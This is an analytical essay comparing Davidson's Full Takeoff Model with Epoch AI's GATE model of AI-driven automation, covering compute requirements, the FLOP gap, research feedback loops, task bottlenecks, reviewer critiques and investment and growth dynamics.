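In this formula each C is the base-10 logarithm of a compute level. The designers cited forecasts, including Davidson's, that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. At current rates a decade of scaling adds about five orders of magnitude to the largest run, so they put early automation at 1e30.5 FLOP. The initial run of 5e25 FLOP is 1e25.7, and the fraction is

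(36.5 − 30.5) / (36.5 − 25.7) = 6 / 10.8 ≈ 0.55

The paper gives the default as 0.55 in its parameter table but as 0.52 in the entry explaining it. The difference hardly matters, since it moves the start of automation by a factor of about two.

Using a fraction guarantees that the early point never falls below a training run that has already happened. It also means that in GATE, a higher requirement for the hardest tasks makes the easiest ones harder to automate. At a fraction of 0.55, lowering T to 1e33 FLOP puts the start of automation at 1e29 FLOP, and raising T to 1e41 puts it at 1e32.6. In Davidson's curve, a higher requirement for the hardest tasks makes the easiest ones easier to automate if the 20% point stays fixed. Neither effect is right when new evidence concerns only the hardest tasks.

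In GATE, the fraction can range from 0.4 to 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of 4.3 to 8.6 orders of magnitude at the default requirement. Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude is just below this range.

The two curves compare as follows, at their default values.

| Share of tasks | Full Takeoff Model (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | GATE (FLOP, 2025 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1e31.1 | Already possible in 2025 |
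| 20% | 1e32 | 1e30.5 by the gap formula, 1e31.2 on the curve |
| 50% | 1e33.7 | 1e33.2 |
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e36.5 |

GATE has two values for the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks because its formulas do not quite match. In the gap formula, that value is 1e30.5, but on the curve, the automated share at that point is the initial 10%. The share reaches 20% with about two-thirds of an order of magnitude more compute. According to a footnote, users could interpret the threshold as either 10% or 20%.

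If algorithms became 100 times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, GATE needs 3 to 15 times more compute than Davidson's model to automate 20% of tasks. GATE's figure looks lower mostly because it assumes 2025 algorithms, while Davidson's 1e32 assumes 2020 algorithms and is equivalent to 1e30 in GATE's units. GATE's 20% also includes the 10% of tasks that computers had taken over by 2025, whereas Davidson's model starts with almost no tasks automated. The 10% estimate is based partly on a study of how automation changed work between 1987 and 2017.

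### Whether tasks lie on one scale

Both curves put every task on a single scale, so that the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that much of Davidson's evidence doesn't measure the gap, which is the distance between the easiest and the hardest paid tasks for AI. Progress within one domain is weak evidence of its size, because AI had already passed the best humans in some domains while remaining far below them in others. Go can overstate the gap, because few people earn a living from it and the range from beginner to champion is much wider than the range anyone pays for. It can also understate the gap, because it leaves out the differences between Go and other work.

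The reviewer suggests plotting tasks on two axes, the intelligence a person needs for a task and how much harder the task is for machines than for people. Brain size and IQ are evidence only about the first axis. Automation has to cover both, so it should take longer than the brain evidence implies. The chimpanzee comparison has the same weakness. Larger primate brains would probably overtake humans at everything at about the same time because their design is similar to ours, but AI has a different design and will probably be useful in many areas long before it overtakes humans in all of them.

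On this view the brain-based figures are lower bounds, so averaging them makes no sense. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, the gap is at least four. The reviewer would rely mainly on comparisons between domains and thinks the differences can add up. If language tasks span four orders of magnitude and reinforcement learning adds another four, the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement-learning task could be eight apart.

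Davidson accepts much of this. He says repeatedly that the brain comparisons underestimate the gap, treats progress within one domain as a soft lower bound, and gives differences between domains the highest weight of any numerical estimate. He still lets the brain figures lower his estimate below five. His best defence is that partial automation is difficult, which may cancel out some of the unevenness in what AI can do. But he doesn't quantify this effect, and the reviewer's logic seems right for the rest, so five or six would have been easier to defend than four. A wider gap would mean a slower takeoff, though in Davidson's model it would also bring AGI sooner, because useful AI would arrive earlier and help with the research.

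The reviewer's objection is about how wide the gap is, and it leaves the idea of a curve intact. Tasks can differ in many ways and still be ranked by the compute AI needs for them, just as Moravec's landscape has a single height at each point. The problem is more serious if tasks need different kinds of training. A very large language-model training run would not automate work that requires a separate reinforcement-learning run, and a better algorithm might help with some tasks but not others. Davidson says his framework fits best with a collection of AI systems, yet he still links automation to the size of one run. GATE does not distinguish between routine and non-routine work, and its list of tasks never grows. Its designers note that the model could use any other curve, but that curve would still depend on a single measure of compute.

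### Enough compute to replace the workers

An AI that can perform a task automates it only if enough copies can run. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to write more than a billion equally useful ones to replace them. Davidson therefore distinguishes between AI that can "readily perform" 20% of tasks and AI that can "readily automate" them, which also requires enough runtime compute. He measures takeoff speed by automation.

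In his full report, running an AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 1e15 FLOP per second for each human-equivalent worker, and running an AGI takes 1e17. (His summary uses 1e16 for AGI.) This gap is two orders of magnitude, while the gap in training compute is four. The training gap is larger because a model ten times as large needs ten times as much compute to run but about 100 times as much to train, and because longer horizons increase only training compute.

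Runtime compute rarely delays automation in Davidson's model, because training AGI takes so much hardware. Hardware that performed 1e36 effective FLOP in a year would run at about 3e28 FLOP per second. After training, it could run about three trillion AGIs at 1e16 FLOP per second each. With his other assumptions, Davidson gets about ten trillion. Runtime compute matters only if AGI takes little compute to train. If training takes less than about 1e28 FLOP, he says, there may not be enough hardware to run enough AGIs to speed up research significantly.

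GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on each task by dividing the runtime compute assigned to the task by the compute that one worker needs. For the easiest tasks, a worker needs 1e15 FLOP per year. GATE bases this figure on early software for reading printed text, which used about a million operations per character. For the hardest tasks, a worker needs 1e24 FLOP per year. This figure is an estimate based on the human brain, raised by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient.

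For the hardest tasks, GATE's compute requirement nearly matches Davidson's 1e17 FLOP per second, or about 3e24 FLOP per year. But for a task at the 20% mark, GATE requires only about 6e16 FLOP per year, while Davidson requires 3e22, or 500,000 times as much. Correcting for the base year would still leave a factor of several thousand. GATE therefore allows a practically unlimited number of AI workers on the first tasks it automates, while Davidson assumes that even an AI for the easier tasks needs about as much compute as a brain.

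### Trading training compute for thinking time

An AI often does better with more runtime compute, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer with plenty of runtime compute might therefore reach AGI-level performance with a smaller training run.

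Davidson gives the example of an AI trained with 1e34 FLOP, 100 times less than his requirement for full automation. A developer with enough hardware to run 100 billion full AGIs could give this weaker AI much more thinking time and perhaps get the output of one billion AGIs. He expects that using more compute to run the AI in this way would reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including this effect in the model brings his best-guess date for AGI forward by about five years.

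Davidson's best-guess scenario leaves the trade out. The reviewer thought this was a mistake, because the results depend heavily on the trade and developers would almost certainly use it. Davidson thought the theory might allow developers to continue the trade almost indefinitely, though experiments supported only a few orders of magnitude. The reviewer disagreed, and built a theoretical model in which the trade stops at about three.

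GATE always includes the trade between training and runtime compute, through the exchange rate m and the runtime multiplier ι in its capability formula. Users can change m from its default of 2 to anything between 1 and 4, and the maximum ι from 1e5 to anything between 1e3 and 1e7. The designers took both defaults from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes that review's rule of thumb that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute. Developers can combine several techniques, and GATE's designers allowed four orders of magnitude for extra thinking, plus one for models trained unusually long to reduce the compute needed to run them.

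At these defaults, extra runtime compute can replace at most 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, which is within Davidson's range and below the reviewer's limit. However, the exchange rate is uncertain. In GATE, doubling the training compute would cut the runtime compute needed for the same output to a quarter. Epoch AI's *train once deploy many ai and increasing returns* gives an example in which doubling it only halves the runtime compute, which corresponds to m = 1. If m were 1 and the maximum stayed at 1e5, extra runtime compute could replace five orders of magnitude of training compute.

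The trade also makes automation begin earlier. GATE's largest run in 2025 is 1e25.7 FLOP, but maximum thinking time makes it as capable as a 1e28.2 FLOP run. The largest run therefore has to grow by a factor of only about 200 before the share of automated tasks starts to rise, compared with about 60,000 if extra thinking did not help.

For the hardest tasks, though, the trade requires far more runtime compute. If the largest run is 1e34 FLOP, the full multiplier raises the compute needed for one digital worker on the hardest task from 1e24 to 1e29 FLOP per year. That is ten times all the runtime compute that GATE assumes the world had in 2025. At 2025 prices and with 2025 algorithms, the hardware would cost about $100 billion. Such an AI could do every task, but people would keep the hardest jobs until chips became much cheaper and algorithms much more efficient, or until someone trained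 a larger model.

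## How automated research speeds up the growth of effective compute

In the Full Takeoff Model, better AI also makes effective compute grow faster, because some of the tasks it automates are part of research on algorithms and chips. A larger training run produces AI that does more of this research, and the research makes the next run larger. GATE has a weaker version of this loop, in which AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer.

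### One step of the loop

The model moves forward in small steps of time. Each step starts from the size of the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in 2020 and a dollar buys 1e18 FLOP, a $1 billion run uses 1e28 effective FLOP. Because these three factors multiply, their growth rates add, so Davidson can forecast each separately.

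The automation curve converts the size of the training run into the share of tasks that AI can perform. The model then calculates the amount of research from the work AI does and from the growth in human researchers and their equipment, which Davidson sets in advance. These two effects multiply, so if human investment doubles the input to chip research and automation doubles it again, the total is four times as large. The research improves software and hardware, while automation in the rest of the economy raises GDP, which increases the money available for training. The next step therefore starts from a larger run.

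Davidson also assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already have automated 40% of those in AI research, which makes takeoff faster.

### Diminishing returns to research

Both models use a semi-endogenous law, in which research produces progress but each gain makes the next one harder. *GATE* writes it for software as

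growth rate of S = θ × I^λ / S^φ

Here S is software efficiency, I is yearly research spending and θ is a constant that matches the formula to current growth. If λ is less than 1, doubling spending less than doubles the speed of progress. If φ is positive, progress slows as software improves. Hardware follows the same law with its own constants.

The ratio λ/φ is the long-run return, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research. Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency and about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar.

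Because the research input is cumulative, a field with a constant staff takes longer to double its total each time. If a field has built up 100,000 researcher-years of work and employs 20,000 people, the first doubling takes five years and the second takes ten. So much hardware research had already been done when Davidson wrote that cumulative spending was growing by only about 5% a year, which was still enough to raise FLOP per dollar by about 25% a year. If annual spending started to grow by 17% a year, it would take about eight years for the growth rate of cumulative spending to exceed 10% a year.

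GATE starts from almost the same returns but reduces them. It treats 1.25 and 5.2 as returns to research labour, and multiplies λ by 0.35 because it assumes that labour grows less than proportionally with spending.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, cumulative spending | 1.25 | 5 |
| GATE, research labour | 1.25 | 5.2 |
| GATE, research spending (the values it uses) | 0.44 | 1.8 |

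The reduction has a large effect. If software becomes 100 times as efficient, continuing to improve it at the original rate takes 40 times as much research labour with a return of 1.25, but about 37,000 times as much money with GATE's return of 0.44. That would raise spending on software research from $5 billion a year to about $190 trillion, well above the world's current annual output. GATE also slows progress as software nears its ceiling. With the default ceiling of 10,000, this halves the growth rate after a hundredfold gain, in addition to the effect of diminishing returns.

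For hardware, the factor of 0.35 may be too low, since Davidson already describes his figure as a return on spending. The factor also makes less sense once AI can do research. Money buys little extra research today partly because good researchers are scarce, but a laboratory that can run AI researchers needs only more chips to expand its research. The GATE paper notes that users can change λ to represent automated research, but at the default value the model probably understates the feedback.

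When AI does all the research, a return above 1 means that software progress accelerates even if nobody builds another chip, because doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. With GATE's original labour figures (λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32), twice as many researchers work 2^0.4 = 1.32 times as fast, while the problems become 2^0.32 = 1.25 times as hard. Each doubling therefore takes about 5% less time than the one before. Davidson calls this a software-only singularity and thinks it more likely than not once AGI exists. However, the speedup is small, and a shortage of compute for experiments could eliminate it.

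Even without any further acceleration, fully automated research could be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* quotes a sample calculation that assumes AGI takes 1e32 FLOP to train, much less than Davidson's best guess. About 20,000 good researchers were doubling software efficiency every two years, so each doubling took 40,000 researcher-years. If a doubling takes 100 times as much work by the time AGI arrives, it will require four million researcher-years. If the training run lasted four months, a tenth of the same hardware could then run about 100 million AGIs. They would complete the doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson gives the time as roughly a month.

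### Bottlenecks from the tasks AI cannot do

Before full automation, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. Both models represent this with a production function that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

output = (average of T^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

T is the amount of work done on each task, and ρ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. In both models ρ is negative, so a task that gets very little work keeps the total low however much work goes into the others. The function can describe GDP or the research done in a year.

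Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, which then has twice as many workers per task. If AI at least matches the human output per task, total output at least doubles. Running more copies of the AI raises output further, but by less and less as the human half becomes the bottleneck. At Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5, even unlimited AI multiplies output by only another factor of 4. Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8.

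In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The exponent is 3 at ρ = −0.5 and about 2.5 at GATE's default of −0.65.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum gain | Maximum gain, ρ = −0.5 | Maximum gain, ρ = −0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 34 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 345 |

Progress in the model accelerates sharply near the end because automating the last tasks raises output the most. Going from 75% to 90% of tasks automated can raise output more than all the earlier automation did.

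Bottlenecks become stronger as ρ becomes more negative. At −5, the lowest value GATE allows, automating half of the tasks multiplies output by at most 2.3. As ρ approaches zero from below, the exponent grows without limit and the bottlenecks vanish. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* mistakenly suggests the opposite, that setting ρ close to zero makes bottlenecks dominate.

These bounds describe a simplified economy without machines. In the full model, capital does a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs without additional capital would multiply GDP by about 6 and the speed of hardware research by about 100. In software research, the physical compute needed for experiments takes the place of capital. Davidson acknowledges that his evidence for the strength of these bottlenecks is only weakly relevant, since no economy has ever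 had unlimited workers of one kind.

### Eight, twelve and five years

Davidson estimates takeoff time in stages, starting with a toy model in which AI does none of the research. The largest training run has to grow by four orders of magnitude. About one of these comes quickly, from using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single run. The other three come at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about 8 years.

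With automation still switched off, the Full Takeoff Model gives a takeoff of about 12 years. It includes delays that the toy model ignores, such as the time between designing a better chip and producing it. It also treats new chips as only an addition to the existing stock. Switching automation on shortens takeoff to about 5 years.

Automation saves seven years, which makes progress about 2.5 times as fast. The saving appears to be only three years in Davidson's summary table because the table lists only the 8-year and 5-year figures.

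The bounds above help explain this factor. Suppose the automated share, x, rises from 20% to 100% by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, and AI speeds up progress by only the minimum factor, 1/(1 − x). Each doubling then takes 1 − x times as long as it would without AI. The average of 1 − x over this range is 0.4, so growth that would take 12 years without AI takes 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 years. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out diminishing returns and the extra gain from running many copies. But it shows that a large speed-up doesn't require exotic assumptions about AI researchers, as long as people can move on to the remaining tasks.

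Automation also explains most of the difference between Davidson's date for AGI and the original biological anchors forecast. With his best-guess inputs, the date moves from 2050 to 2044. He estimates that AI speeding up research and economic growth before AGI brings the date forward by about six years, and that faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run brings it forward by about two. Other parts of the model, such as delays, push it back by about two years.

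### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

If the requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but makes AGI arrive earlier. For example, suppose the largest run is 1e28 FLOP, AGI needs 1e36, and human effort alone adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Once AI can do 20% of tasks, progress averages one order of magnitude a year.

With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI reaches 20% at 1e32 after ten years, and AGI follows four years later. With a gap of six, AI reaches 20% at 1e30 after five years, and AGI follows six years later. The wider gap makes takeoff two years longer, but AGI arrives after 11 years instead of 14 because AI helps with more of the growth in effective compute.

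One critic accepts this arithmetic but doubts that the relationship holds in practice, because whatever widens the gap may also change other things. If practical obstacles slow the later stages of automation, for instance, they probably also make it harder for AI to replace people in research. The critic widened the gap from four to seven orders of magnitude, lowered ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed any tradeoff between training and runtime compute. AGI then came later in the model, although its training requirement was the same. At ρ = −1.25, automating half of research multiplies its output by at most 3.5, compared with 8 at Davidson's −0.5.

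Davidson's best reply is that his claim is only about the gap, while this example changes three inputs. The mechanism still holds, but it is a poor rule for updating a forecast. Someone who learns that takeoff will be slow needs to know why before moving their predicted date for AGI earlier or later.

The critic also measured how stretching the automation curve below 20% affects the model's dates. Raising the requirement for AGI to 1e39 FLOP while keeping the 20% point fixed makes "wake-up" happen about two and a half years earlier. Wake-up is the point, at 6% automation, when the model's investors respond to AI's potential. When the critic rewrote the curve so that the easy tasks stayed where they were, takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson answered that if tasks above 20% are bunched together, those below probably are too, which is reasonable when the evidence concerns tasks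 in general.

A broader complaint is that Davidson defends his inputs at length but says much less about why his equations combine them correctly. He argues, for example, that takeoff is unlikely to last decades unless AGI is very hard to train. Yet AI developers might automate the easy tasks, run short of good data for the rest and lose their investors. Takeoff would then be long even though AGI required only modest compute to train. The model leaves out data, so it cannot represent scenarios of this kind, which weakens his conclusion that a long takeoff is unlikely.

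### What depends on the inherited threshold

The research law, the fitted returns and the bottleneck bounds do not depend on Cotra's estimate. Automating half of AI research multiplies its output by 2 to 8 whether this happens at 1e28 or 1e34 FLOP, so someone who rejects the biological anchors method can still accept the feedback loop.

The dates depend on the threshold. At a growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, lowering the whole automation curve by a factor of ten makes every milestone arrive about two and a half years earlier.

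The threshold also affects the length of takeoff, even if the gap stays the same. When Davidson wrote, a developer could still raise the share of the world's AI chips used for one training run by three to four orders of magnitude, but he expected only one or two to remain by 2030. If the threshold is low, takeoff begins while developers can still raise this share a lot, and a few years of rising spending can cover most of the gap. If it is high, they have already raised the share as far as they can and have to wait for better chips, better algorithms and a larger chip industry.

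New kinds of work raise a harder problem, because the 100% in the model refers to a fixed list of tasks. If automation creates jobs that AI cannot yet do, automating every task on the list does not fully automate the economy, and the explosive growth at the end may not happen. Davidson suggests including the new tasks in the training requirement and making ρ more negative. The critic objects that the requirement then depends on which tasks exist when AGI arrives, and so on events the model should predict. The objection seems right, because Cotra estimated a fixed amount of compute and her method does not show how it would grow with the economy.

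### Five arguments for longer timelines

Trent Kannegieter accepts the feedback loop, but in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* he gives five independent arguments that it will run more slowly than Davidson expects.

Good data may become scarce. Text written by AI is filling the web, and models that train on it can lose the rarer parts of the original distribution. Copyright lawsuits, unions and publishers may also make human work unavailable. Davidson replied that synthetic data might end up better than random internet text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that better algorithms get the same capability from less data as well as less compute, so software progress does not need ever more data. But it does need better data, much of which still comes from human experts. A data shortage therefore seems more likely to slow software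 progress than to halt it.

Kannegieter also doubts that more compute can give 2020-style models common sense. He cites a test of abstract reasoning on which people scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 33%, and argues that firms will not hand safety-critical work to systems that fail in unfamiliar situations. This is his only argument that directly challenges the assumption behind the inherited threshold. Davidson thought abstraction might come with scale, but accepted that full automation might need new ideas, for example about memory. The test results are now weaker evidence, since later models are far more capable. The point about safety-critical work holds up better, but it matters less for the feedback loop, because AI research and chip design involve fewer regulators and wary customers than medicine or driving.

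Kannegieter uses an argument about GDP to challenge the lower bound on the gains from automation. He imagines a trader who earns $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000, and an algorithm that brings in $140,000 without a salary. The bank should choose the algorithm even though it does the job slightly worse, so the assumption that AI matches human output per task fails. Displaced workers also may not find equally productive jobs. In one study he cites, telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation were ten times as likely to be in lower-paying professions a decade later.

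Davidson agreed that his GDP assumptions were aggressive and unrealistic, but thought that the share of GDP invested in AI mattered much more than total GDP. A bank can also run the algorithm on many more trades than a single trader could make. The model already includes Kannegieter's further point that automated work loses value relative to other work, because a negative ρ has this effect.

Kannegieter's most quantitative argument concerns how well research divides among many workers. The model raises research input to the power of 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.6 times as fast. He notes that the study behind this exponent estimates 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. Rival companies and countries duplicate one another's work, and inexperienced investors fund hopeless projects. With the best-guess settings, lowering the exponent to 0.1 delays full automation from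 2040 to 2045. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo found a delay of only two or three years with other settings.

The exponent matters most when AI researchers become abundant. The 100 million AGIs in the earlier example outnumber the 20,000 human researchers by 5,000 to 1. With an exponent of 0.7, they make research almost 400 times faster, but with an exponent of 0.1, only 2.3 times faster.

Davidson gave good reasons to expect a milder penalty for adding AI researchers than for adding human ones. When a field expands quickly, salaries rise and new recruits are less able on average, and both make extra spending look less productive. Copies of an AI do not become less able as their number grows. A laboratory could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which avoids having to divide the work among many. Kannegieter answered that faster researchers at competing firms would still duplicate each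 other's efforts.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* offers a way to reconcile the two views. It proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the "parallelization technology" (such as teams of AI agents) that divides and coordinates it. Historically, this technology has mostly kept up with research effort, but it might not if the number of researchers suddenly multiplied by thousands. A fixed exponent cannot represent this, so neither 0.7 nor 0.1 is likely to be right throughout takeoff.

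The last argument concerns a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Kannegieter estimates that an invasion would set hardware back by about 20 months. He cites a forecast of a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. These figures imply an average delay of about eight months, or less if factories elsewhere catch up in the meantime. Software research could also continue on existing chips. An invasion would matter a great deal if it happened during a five-year takeoff, but the risk of one shifts the expected date of AGI less than changing the training requirement by one order of magnitude does.

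## Investment and economic growth before and after full automation

A takeoff model also has to determine how much people spend on chips, research and training runs. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending follows fixed rules based on what AI can already do. In GATE, a planner knows from the start how much compute full automation will take and decides how much it is worth spending to reach it.

### Fixed rules in the Full Takeoff Model

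In Davidson's model, spending on AI grows at preset rates until wake-up, which occurs at about 6% automation, and at faster preset rates after that. The model caps the cost of a single training run at about 1% of world product, or roughly $1 trillion in an economy of $100 trillion.

This cap limits how much of the training requirement spending alone can meet. If a dollar buys 1e18 FLOP, a trillion-dollar training run performs 1e30 FLOP. Davidson's requirement for AGI is 1e36 effective FLOP, so the remaining six orders of magnitude have to come from better algorithms, cheaper hardware and a larger world economy.

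Investors in this model react only to automation that AI has already achieved. Once AI has automated more than 6% of tasks, they raise spending at the same rates whether full automation requires 1e34 FLOP or 1e38. Real investors look further ahead. According to *GATE*, major AI companies spent about $50 billion a quarter in 2024, a year after Davidson estimated that AI had automated less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

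### A planner who knows the requirement

GATE goes to the opposite extreme and gives its decision-maker perfect foresight. The planner acts for a typical household and maximises

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person at time t, n is population growth (0.25% a year by default) and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year). The exponent η (1.45 by default) determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

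Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, such as buildings and machines. The planner also divides the available computation between training AI and running it. This comes to five independent choices a year, or 800 over the 160 years the program covers. The program adjusts these choices repeatedly until the household's total stops improving.

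A planner who knows the automation curve has a reason to spend long before AI brings in any money. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year. Suppose investing more today would bring full automation in ten years instead of eleven, and the extra year would be worth $50 trillion. Discounted at 5% a year, that gain is worth about $30 trillion now. If consumption per person doubles in the meantime, an extra dollar will matter less to people, and the gain falls to about $11 trillion. Even the lower figure is more than 50 times the $200 billion that GATE uses for annual spending on AI compute at the start of 2025.

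### The cost of building quickly

If chips always cost the same, the planner could buy a huge number of them at once. GATE limits this with adjustment costs, which make computing capacity more expensive the faster it grows. At the default settings, they multiply the normal price by

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

where x is the capacity added in a year, as a multiple of what already exists. Adding 10% costs 1.3 times the normal price per chip. Adding 100% costs 10 times the normal price, and adding 200% costs 39 times. The designers chose such a steep curve because chip production depends on specialised equipment and materials, and a new factory takes around two years to start producing.

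The effect is large at the planner's level of spending. GATE starts with 1e28 FLOP a year of computing capacity. By this formula, spending $200 billion would add about 1.3 times that amount in a year, and spending $20 trillion would add about 5.1 times, so a hundred times the money buys only about four times as much new capacity.

Adjustment costs slow the build-up, but they also make it worth starting early, because buying chips over many years is much cheaper than buying them all in one. Depreciation favors waiting, because chips lose 30% of their capacity each year, so most of the capacity bought five years too early is gone before it is needed. Computation used for training lasts, however, because GATE treats training as one continuous run that only grows. Software research is also worth starting early, since better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while hardware research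 improves only new ones.

Other capital is much easier to expand. Doubling it within a year costs 1.5 times the normal price, and an investment equal to the whole existing stock adds about 73% to it. (The paper's parameter table says that adjustment costs consume about 70% of such an investment, but the formula gives 27%.)

### Investment and growth at the default settings

According to the March 2025 launch post for *GATE*, investment in computing capacity may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. In the model, investment shifts from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centres while AI still produces little. At the default settings, the model's planner immediately devotes about 20% of world output to AI. Potlogea and Ho give a starting share of 24%, or about $25 trillion in 2025.

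World output then grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. For the whole period of automation, the launch post gives a growth range of 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3% a year.

Growth can be this fast while humans still do most tasks because the automated share rises so quickly. Suppose AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30% and has practically unlimited workers for them. By the bottleneck formula, at GATE's default ρ of −0.65, this multiplies the economy's total labour input by 1.9. In GATE's production function, output rises with labour input to the power of 0.65, so output grows by about 51% even without any new machines. That is 23% a year if the change takes two years, but only 4% a year if it takes ten.

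The same arithmetic helps explain why stronger bottlenecks seldom prevent a large acceleration, a result that surprised Potlogea and Ho. At ρ = −5, the strongest setting GATE allows, increasing the share of automated tasks from 10% to 30% still raises output by 22%, or 10% a year over two years. The growth rate depends more on how fast AI moves along the automation curve than on how strong the bottlenecks are, and that speed depends heavily on the training requirement.

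The 2027 figure also depends on a planner putting about a quarter of world output into AI from 2025, which no government or company came close to doing. Growth far below 23% in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence about the training requirement.

### From 1e33 to 1e41 FLOP

Epoch AI's documentation for GATE lists the training requirement among the most important parameters, along with the FLOP gap fraction and the returns to hardware and software research. The size of the training requirement's effect follows from the other default settings. The costs in the table below are for enough chips to complete the training run in one year, at the normal 2025 price of $1 per 1e18 FLOP a year of computing capacity.

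| | Requirement of 1e33 | 1e36.5 (default) | 1e41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the largest training run before AI automates new tasks | 6 times | 200 times | 24,000 times |
| Further growth in compute to go from 10% to 30% of tasks | 8 times | 20 times | 75 times |
| Smallest training run that allows full automation (effective FLOP) | 1e30.5 | 1e34 | 1e38.5 |
| Cost of the chips with 2025 algorithms | $3 trillion | $10,000 trillion | $300 million trillion |
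| Cost of the chips with algorithms at GATE's ceiling | $300 million | $1 trillion | $30,000 trillion |

(The training runs are 2.5 orders of magnitude smaller than the requirement because they assume the maximum thinking time.)

With a requirement of 1e33, the planner could almost buy full automation outright, because the chips would cost less than 3% of a year's world output at normal prices. The main delay would be the time it takes to build factories. At the default requirement, the planner needs research as well as money, because the chips for full automation are unaffordable with 2025 algorithms but cost only about 1% of world output once algorithms reach their ceiling.

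If training required 1e41 FLOP, it would cost almost 300 times world output even with perfect algorithms. Hardware would have to improve too. At GATE's default limit of 1e23 FLOP a year per dollar, the chips would cost about $300 billion. A planner would then have good reason to spend more on research at first and buy most of the chips later, since chips bought in 2025 would wear out long before the algorithms were ready.

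A higher requirement also makes growth more gradual, because it spreads automation in GATE over more orders of magnitude of compute. If compute grew tenfold every year, AI would take about eleven months to go from automating 10% of tasks to 30% with a requirement of 1e33, but almost two years with 1e41. In practice the difference would be larger, because the planner would also reach each level of compute more slowly.

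According to the launch post, even with modest returns to research, the world could within two decades gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks. This result depends on an assumed compute requirement, and Cotra's distribution includes values that would put automation much earlier or much later.

### After full automation

Before full automation, the human workforce limits growth in GATE. The workforce grows by only 0.25% a year, and doubling the stock of machines without adding labour raises output by just 27%. Once AI can do every task, chips can supply labour as well. Doubling chips and machines together then doubles output, so the economy can keep growing at a steady, high rate as long as it reinvests enough. Economists call this an AK model, after the equation in which output is proportional to capital.

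Land and natural resources could prevent this, since nobody can build more of them. GATE has a setting for the weight of such fixed factors, which is zero by default. At the highest weight allowed, 0.3, doubling both chips and machines would raise output by only 62%, and growth would slow as the economy got larger.

Another simplification lowers GATE's growth estimates. AI research in the model improves only chips and algorithms, not other technologies such as medicine or steelmaking. The designers left out these wider improvements partly because, at many parameter values, they would make growth accelerate towards infinity, and a planner who maximises future consumption can't compare infinite totals. They acknowledge that this may make their estimates too conservative.

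Epoch AI warns that GATE probably makes poor predictions around full automation and afterwards. For example, the model's planner stops training AI once AI can do every task on the list, because better models would have nothing left to automate. Real companies would presumably keep training, since it would also be valuable to have AI that can do things no person can do.

### A planner with doubts

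The default planner is certain that AI will eventually automate every task. An optional add-on replaces this certainty with a list of possible automation curves, each with a probability. The curves are identical at first, but some stop rising at a lower share of tasks than others. When AI passes one of these limits, the planner rules out that curve and raises the probabilities of the remaining curves in proportion.

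Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance that automation stops at 50% of tasks, 30% that it stops at 80%, and 20% that it never stops. Once AI passes 50% of tasks, the paper's rule, which is the standard one for updating probabilities, raises the second probability to 60% and the third to 40%. The documentation gives 55% and 45% for the same example because it divides the rejected curve's 50% equally between the two remaining curves.

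Two other add-ons make the planner's world less favourable. Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, since rivals can copy it. The "R&D wedge" represents this by making the planner underestimate what research spending will achieve, by a factor of 8 at the default setting. The last add-on keeps workers in their original tasks, so those whose work AI takes over cannot help with the tasks that remain.

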